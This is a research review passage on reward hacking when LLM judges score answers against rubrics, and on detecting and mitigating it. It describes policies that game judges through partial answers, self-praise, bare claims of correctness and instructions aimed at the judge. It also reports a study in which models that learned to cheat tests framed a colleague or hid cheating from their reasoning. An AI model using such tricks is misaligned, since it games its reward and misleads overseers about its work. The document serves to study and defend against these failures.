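Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers. The gold standard was a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge agreed with it on 92.1%.

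Every 25 steps, the researchers asked what share of the newly earned credit was undeserved. For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $n_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous check. Let $u_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Suppose a policy newly earns 5 points for naming the bleeding risk of taking warfarin with ibuprofen and 3 points for sending the user to a professional. If the whole panel rejects the first credit and accepts the second, 5 of the 8 new points are undeserved, a rate of 62.5%. This measure is conservative because a credit counts as undeserved only if every panel member rejects it.

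| Domain and training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem. Their medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

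The exploitation rate can rise because undeserved credit becomes more common or because real improvement runs out. Both probably happened here. The policy improved at first, and the panel's average score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 before falling to 0.36.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives a separate check. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

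### How rubric judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits and had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge had gone wrong in each. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. A criterion might ask for a warning about bleeding and a safer painkiller, and the judge credits a reply that gives only the warning.
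- In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied. If a reply says "check with your pharmacist first", the judge may assume that it has warned about bleeding.
- In 29.4%, it accepted something related but different. A reply might discuss drug interactions in general, and the judge credits it with naming this one.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. That mix also hardly changed during training or between medicine and science. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds. The similarity between the judges comes partly from the method, because one model described all the cases and a smaller version of it sorted them.

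The panel also makes mistakes, so some of the credits counted as undeserved may have been deserved. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong training judge did about as well, scoring about 80. The weak judge scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science.

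### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three leading models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic that uses only the policy and the rubric. This diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, measures how close the policy has come to answering as if it had been given the rubric.

At each check, the policy receives a question together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to those answers, first without the rubric and then with it:

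$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to cover the rubric's criteria without access to it, the gap moves towards zero.

The answers written with the rubric are a good target. Even before training, the panel scored the model's answers to medical questions 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The scores with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so a closing gap meant that the ordinary answers were improving.

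In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing or reversed in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward was highest at or near the end, so it did not reveal that the panel's score had peaked earlier. The evidence comes from one run per setting, and the method needs access to the policy's probabilities.

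The diagnostic also treats the rubric as the goal. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without the rubrics.

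The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer might be false, vague or padded.

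The policy changed accordingly: by weight, it went from meeting 27.6% of the "contain this" criteria to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the "avoid this" criteria to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contain this" criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more claims, both true and false. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations, and they didn't run the obvious test of training another policy with rebalanced rubrics.

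The comparison also depends on the instructions given to the judges without rubrics, who were told to rate conciseness and to mark down answers that list many items but get several wrong. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalize habits learned in training. No doctors or patients compared the answers. The drop in factual correctness, which all three judges reported, is harder to dismiss than the drop in conciseness.

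A stronger judge reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one in medicine, and 1.65 and 0.31 in science. If the rubric is incomplete, more accurate judging can only train the policy to satisfy that rubric more closely.

### Does reward hacking lead to other misbehaviour?

A policy that learns to cheat on its reward in one task might start to misbehave in other tasks as well, which would make an error in the reward much more serious. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that models at Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

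Outside researchers couldn't repeat that experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training environments aren't public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models. They trained two OLMo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems whose tests had three deliberate loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes either from a prompt that described them and told the model not to use them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 invented documents that discussed them.

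All four models learned to cheat in most settings with the prompts, but only the OLMo models did with the documents. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. After training on the documents and then learning to cheat, the two runs of the smaller OLMo model had average misbehaviour rates of 12.8% and 10.0% across the tests, compared with 6.3% and 5.7% for the larger model.

Most of the increase came from one test, which checked whether a model would frame a colleague. The smaller OLMo model did so in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. Rates on most other tests stayed below 10%. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

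The study included a control, in which models went through the same training with the loopholes closed. The larger OLMo model misbehaved significantly more after learning to cheat than its control did. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

The documents may cause part of the effect. Two of the four models misbehaved more after training on them, before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such increase. Training on thousands of texts about cheating may teach a model more than a few loopholes.

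Golechha and colleagues also found that, with a stronger KL penalty, the larger OLMo model more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning. They speculate that such a model has memorised a trick rather than chosen to cheat, and that this kind of cheating spreads less to other behaviour.

Learning to cheat sometimes leads to wider misbehaviour, but it is still unclear when. The open-model experiments used programming tests with planted loopholes, so they provide little evidence about policies that learn to mislead a judge in writing. Such a policy practises deceiving a reader, which may carry over to conversations with people more easily than a trick for passing a test.

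## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

A generative judge and the policy it scores are often the same kind of network, so a developer can use one model as both. The model writes a group of answers, then scores each one against a rubric.

Using the policy as its own judge removes the need for a second model, which matters when the policy has more than a trillion parameters. It also lets the judge use everything the policy has learned. In *Generative Verifiers*, training the judge to solve problems made it better at checking solutions. The judge also improves as the policy does, whereas a separate, fixed judge can fall behind.

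The drawback of having a model grade its own answers is that the same mistakes can affect both the answers and the grades. A model that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin will write that advice and then mark it as correct.

### What production reports say

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the clearest published case of a model supplying its own reward. For V3, DeepSeek had trained a separate reward model from V3's checkpoints, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. For V4, it dropped scalar reward models. On tasks that rules can't check, the model in training scores answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust and says it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

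This training produces specialist models for particular areas. The released model then learns to imitate more than ten of them, so a flaw in the judging could still reach users.

DeepSeek's report covers the self-judging in one paragraph, with no error rates and no comparison with a separate judge. The DeepSeek (2026) model card doesn't mention reward models.

Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a similar arrangement. The model uses rubrics to compare its own answers in pairs. Its training as a judge continues on tasks with checkable answers, which is meant to keep its judgements of other tasks accurate. Neither report shows how often the judge is wrong or whether it gets worse during training.

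The closest public experiment is much smaller. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models solve Countdown puzzles and judge their own solutions. The goal in each puzzle is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The judge's accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the policy began to exploit it, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true success rate rose throughout, from just over 60% to over 80% for an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters. The untuned version improved with only one of two judging prompts.

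Countdown suits self-judging because checking an expression takes one line of arithmetic. DeepSeek uses self-judging for tasks that are hard to check, so this result is weak evidence about V4.

### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) made this approach well known. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for DPO, and the improved model then repeated the process, again writing and scoring the answers itself.

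That training rewarded good answers but not good judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which the model compares its own judgements and learns from the better ones. This step adds no outside information, because the same model judges the judgements. Shan and Shao connect today's self-evolving rubrics to these two methods.

### The majority answer as the label

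For questions with short answers, the reward can come from agreement among the model's own answers, without a written judgement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The method trains on the test questions without using their correct answers.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a maths contest. Qwen models may have memorised some of these benchmarks, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved, from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. A model can also become more accurate than the majority-vote labels it first trained on. On another contest set, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training.

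Some of the gain may have come from the smaller model learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of middle difficulty, so difficulty wasn't its main problem. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%.

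### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12 and the policy writes eight answers:

| Final answer | Number of answers | Reward given | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 9, 14 and 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The label is 7, which is wrong. But five of the eight rewards are right, because five wrong answers also fail to match the wrong label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In general, if a share $m$ of the answers match a wrong label and a share $c$ are correct, the share of correct rewards is

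$$1 - m - c$$

Here that is 1 − 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.625. The AIME answers were even more scattered, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. If 37% of the labels and 92% of the rewards were right, then about 87% of the rewards on questions with wrong labels must have been right.

The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most of the correct rewards were zeros given to wrong answers. The policy solved only about 13% of the problems at the start, so giving every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time.

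GRPO also learns mainly from the few answers that get a reward of 1. In the example, the two wrong answers of 7 each get an advantage of +1.73, while the correct answer and the other wrong answers each get −0.58. The false-positive rate is 2/7 and the false-negative rate is 1, so Youden's index $J$ is −0.29, and training on this question pushes the policy toward the wrong answer. Training on questions with correct labels has to offset this.

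*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong labels. If the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 35% of the time, a majority vote over a small sample may pick the wrong one by chance, and more samples help. If the percentages are reversed, more samples make the wrong label more likely.

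### Confidence as the reward

A reward can also come from the policy's confidence in what it writes. Self-certainty measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.51, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.02. The reward at each position does not depend on which token the policy then writes.

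Other versions reward the probability of the whole answer or a low average entropy. The probability of the whole answer shrinks with every extra token, so the policy learned to write very short answers in tests by He and colleagues. Entropy-based rewards led it to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting got worse more slowly.

### Why the policy becomes more certain, right or wrong

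He and colleagues show that majority voting strengthens whatever answer the policy already favours. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If a round of training reached the best possible policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, measured from the start of that round, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a 40% share rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three updates. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. In a test on one maths problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 99.8% in 50 steps.

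In another test, He and colleagues used an entropy-based reward to train a separate copy of a model on each of 25 problems. The model's top answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three of them. On the other 22, the model just became more certain.

This process also removes the lucky hits. When a wrong majority answer makes up 17% of the answers, most rewards on that question are still right, but at most 5% are right once its share reaches 95%. When all the answers agree, the question gives GRPO no further training signal.

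Training on wrong labels can improve accuracy on other questions. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, and training on them raised scores on two separate contests. They attribute the gains to greater certainty, which helps wherever the policy's most likely answer is right. As with the gains from random rewards, a better score doesn't show that the labels were accurate.

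### Collapse

This kind of training can be stable on a small set of problems. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with majority voting for 600 steps, and it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. They suggest that a small set changes the policy only locally. Most of the test sets used by Zuo et al. were small, which may explain their large gains.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first did as well as training with the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps.

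Changing the settings mostly changed how soon the collapse happened. A KL penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps. Sampling more answers for each vote made it happen sooner. Runs with 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

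Gupta and Joshi report that in a run from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the accuracy of the policy's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. A policy can earn this reward by always writing the same answer, without solving the problem. The paper's remedy leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so training changes the reasoning but doesn't directly reinforce the answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such fixes delay collapse but can't correct an answer that the policy consistently gets wrong.

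Average accuracy can hide the damage. Suppose a policy solves each of ten problems 60% of the time. After training, it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Its average has risen to 70%, but it has lost the ability to solve three problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that 21.6% of problems were lost in this way across their three models and only 0.7% were newly learned, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

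### Training a judge on its own verdicts

A judge can also learn from its own majority votes. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare two answers eight times, counting each judgement as +1 for the second answer or −1 for the first. The label is the sign of the average of these judgements plus the average of the labels from earlier passes through the data. If three judgements favour the second answer and five favour the first, the current average is −0.25. If the past labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25, so the label favours the second answer.

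Using past labels makes training more stable, but it also makes an early mistake hard to correct. If all the past labels favour one answer, the next label can't favour the other, even if all eight current judgements do.

The judge also receives a bonus of 0.1 when its verdict matches the label and its critique is among the closest in meaning to the others it wrote. This could favour generic critiques, since a stock phrase is easy to repeat.

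The table gives the average score on five preference benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Plain majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current and past votes | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current and past votes, with critique bonus | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The judge trained with the full method beat the one trained on human labels, but only the first got the critique bonus. Without the bonus, the two did about equally well. That is still a good result for a method that needs no labels, although the study didn't use any of these judges to train a policy.

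### Do judges prefer their own text?

Language models can favour their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as a judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's outputs, or on those of another model in the judge's family.

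When a model judges its own answers under GRPO, much of its bias toward its own writing cancels, because the same policy wrote every answer in the group. A preference for the most familiar wording within the group is more of a problem. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and colleagues, 2024) found that judges overrated text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A reward with this bias would work partly like a confidence reward, making the policy's usual phrases even more common.

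Self-preference also affects the final evaluation. If the gold-standard judge comes from the same model family as the policy, it may share the preferences that training has strengthened and so fail to detect the drift. A judge from another family, or a person, is a better check.

### How much outside checking is enough?

A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that accepts the majority answer as a label only after proving it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For one of its three models, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 when training used the true answers. The check is imperfect because a language model first has to translate the answer into Lean, and about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong.

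In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random. This is likely because many random labels only confirm a majority answer that was already right. In one test on MATH-500, the majority answer was right about 74% of the time.

Even a weak check can help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers before the vote. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the tool-confirmed answers were correct. But giving those answers more weight in the vote beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

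This is possible because most of the answers checked were wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are right, and the tool confirms 8 of those and 16 of the 90 wrong ones. Only a third of the confirmed answers are right, but a right answer is more than four times as likely to be confirmed as a wrong one. Throwing out all the unconfirmed answers made results worse, perhaps because it also discarded some right ones.

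These checks all rely on problems with definite answers. For an essay or medical advice, a person would usually provide the outside check, and none of these studies shows how many human judgements a self-judging model needs.

### A frozen judge or an updated one?

A developer who uses the policy as its own judge can freeze a copy of it or let the judge change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi compared the two directly, using self-certainty as the reward. The policy began to exploit the frozen judge at around step 100, but it did not exploit the updated judge during the 150-step experiment. In longer runs by other researchers, however, training with an updated self-certainty judge collapsed too.

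A frozen judge's flaws, like those of a fixed rubric or verifier, are easier to study and to exploit. Its scores also remain comparable throughout training. An updated judge may stop rewarding a trick that used to work, or it may come to reward whatever the policy now does.

Updating the judge seems safest when it also learns from something other than the policy's own opinions, as Kimi K2's judge does from tasks with checkable answers. No published experiment has tested this by training the same large model with a frozen judge, with an updated judge, and with an updated judge that also learns from outside answers.

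Updating the judge also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. If the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the answers may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient. Scoring old and new answers with the same frozen judge can help show which happened.

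## Can drift be predicted, detected and corrected?

Testing a judge before training can reveal its flaws but not which of them a policy will exploit, because that also depends on how often the policy writes the kind of answer that triggers each flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combined the two rates into one number, exposure, and used it to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

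### Exposure

The exposure of a flawed pattern is the number of undeserved rewards it can be expected to earn in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. Take two patterns and 256 answers per step:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
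|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction addressed to the judge | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |
| A bare claim that the answer is correct | 2% | 60% | 3.1 |

The judge is more likely to wrongly reward an instance of the first pattern, but the policy receives more rewards in total from the second. If a pattern needs about 400 rewards to become established, the second reaches that number in 130 steps and the first in about 350. In practice, both would take fewer steps, because each reward makes the pattern more common.

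Lyu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to solve maths problems. They looked at 14 kinds of pattern, including empty symbols, false claims of authority and openers that announce reasoning but contain none. The policy almost never wrote these by itself, and only 19 of about 175,000 sampled answers matched any of them.

The researchers therefore planted the flawed patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, with a different share for each of three starting policies. Because the same judge graded each pattern at all three frequencies, the researchers could separate the effect of frequency from the effect of the judge's weakness.

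The 36 training runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered each combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more used the other three judges on hard problems, and three control runs had no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

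Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in only 6, and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. Exposure also predicted the timing, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

Exposure has less of an advantage in predicting whether a pattern gets exploited at all. In the 24 main runs, an exploited pattern ranked above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% of the time by acceptance rate. The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. With the same three starting policies and hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% balanced accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% in only one run.

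Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten more runs. In six of these, they planted two patterns, one more frequent and the other more readily accepted. Together the patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps.

The other four runs simulated a patch by rejecting one pattern with a rule. The prediction from exposure was right in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary answers 26% of the time, so the pattern offered almost no advantage.

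### Hard problems and later exploits

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs with hard problems and planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs with easy problems. Accepted answers are rarer on hard problems, so early in training GRPO gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

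Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and acceptance rate matters more later in training. In the example above, suppose bare claims of correctness come to fill most of each group. The average reward is then about 0.6, so a bare claim no longer earns an advantage, but an instruction that the judge accepts 90% of the time does. If the policy still writes such instructions occasionally, they can replace the bare claims. This happened in three of the six two-pattern runs, where the second pattern began to spread 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end.

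The experiment has other limits. The policy was small, training lasted only 300 steps, and the planted patterns replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in most runs. The control runs showed no exploitation, so the study doesn't show how often these patterns would emerge naturally.

The audit also covers only patterns that somebody has listed, so it can't show whether a judge would accept a new trick that the policy finds later. Some newer judges already resist the listed patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of problems, so the researchers didn't train against it.

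Still, the audit needed only 4,000 sampled answers per starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, plus tests of the judge on 471 problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar audit for programming tests, which used 16 sampled programs per task to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those undeserved rewards.

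### A second judge that never gives the reward

During training, a developer can periodically score the policy's answers with a stronger judge from another model family. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*, using questions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the held-out judge. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but expensive for scoring every training answer.

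An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on medical rubrics reached its best held-out score, 31.2%, around step 240. The score then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. A policy trained on science rubrics lost about 22 points from its peak.

The direction of the curves matters more than the gap between them. A held-out judge that is always ten points too strict lowers its whole curve, but it can't make that curve fall while the other one rises. A judge that becomes stricter about a style the policy has just adopted could cause such a fall, so reading some answers is still worthwhile. The self-internalization gap described earlier gives a warning with less work if the policy's probabilities are available.

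### An agent that reads the training logs

Methods for detecting reward hacking are hard to test because nobody knows exactly when hacking began in an ordinary training run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a testbed called CHERRL to solve this problem. One judge scores the answer normally. A second checks for a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. Training uses the total, while the researchers track the first judge's score separately.

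They date the start of hacking to the step at which the gap between the two scores and the frequency of the planted feature among high-scoring answers have both passed set thresholds.

The detector, RHDA, is a language-model agent that gets the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate scores. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and writes code to count how often the shortcut appears. It then searches for the step at which the shortcut began to spread.

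RHDA found the hacking in all six runs. Its best version's estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of one run in which the shortcut spread slowly. General-purpose coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, and monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. RHDA's main advantage seems to be that it compares answers over time, since self-praise in a single answer may look harmless. But every run contained hacking and had only one planted bias, so these results don't show how often RHDA raises false alarms or how well it handles several biases at once.

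The testbed also provides an early forecast of when hacking will begin. Over the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues used an odds ratio to compare how often the planted feature appeared in good and bad answers. If 20% of good answers and 30% of bad ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.2/0.8)/(0.3/0.7), or 0.58. Features with higher ratios were exploited sooner on both datasets. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57, and hacking began after 460 steps or more. Blessing phrases in medical answers had a ratio of 1.02, and hacking began at step 68. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads with them, as Egashira and colleagues found for their trigger words.

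### Hiding part of the rubric

Once a developer knows that a policy exploits the reward, the next step is to reduce how much reward the policy gets from the exploit. Many fixes exist, but Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

Rubric Dropout is one of the simplest fixes. At every training step, it removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge marks every criterion in one call anyway, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

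This might help because a trick that satisfies one criterion gets a much noisier reward than a broad improvement. Suppose two answers each beat the group average by 5 points, one through a single 5-point criterion and the other through five 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2.5 and the second only 1.1. Yang and colleagues treat this explanation as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

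They tested the method on the natural mistakes of GPT-4o-mini, which tended to give too much credit. The table shows the held-out judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

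Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, so the small medical differences are less certain than the science ones.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward clear organisation, independent 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which improved the held-out scores further in both domains. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0, below the score from ordinary training. This weighting may have put more optimisation pressure on the criteria that the policy was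 already exploiting.

### Giving the judge less to work with

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's role in grading answers to questions about images. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to report sales of 40 units from a chart. An ordinary judge given the correct number may credit an answer that never states it. In this method, a language model extracts the number from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct number nor the chart, so it can't take the number from them. A judge grades only the criteria that no program can check.

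The researchers constructed 1,000 bad answers of four kinds to test the reward model. The table gives the percentage of false positives for the full method and for three weaker versions.

| Bad answer | Full method | Image visible | Correct values visible | No program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis without a final answer | 11.5 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Irrelevant | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
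| Written to fool the judge | 18.0 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 21.2 |

All four versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown these differences. The differences are modest, and the full method still makes many mistakes on answers written to fool it.

The complete system also gives no reward to a reply that fails an essential criterion. In the warfarin example, a reply that named the bleeding risk but recommended ibuprofen earned 0.375. If avoiding that recommendation were an essential criterion, the reply would earn 0.

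Policies trained with this system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 benchmarks, than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. The comparison changes the rubrics and the scoring formula as well as what the judge receives, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding information from the judge.

### Patching the judge

A developer can also collect answers that the judge wrongly accepts and retrain it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu did this in the maths experiment mentioned earlier, in which five of ten runs collapsed. Retraining cut the average number of false positives during policy training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But the researchers then searched again and found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

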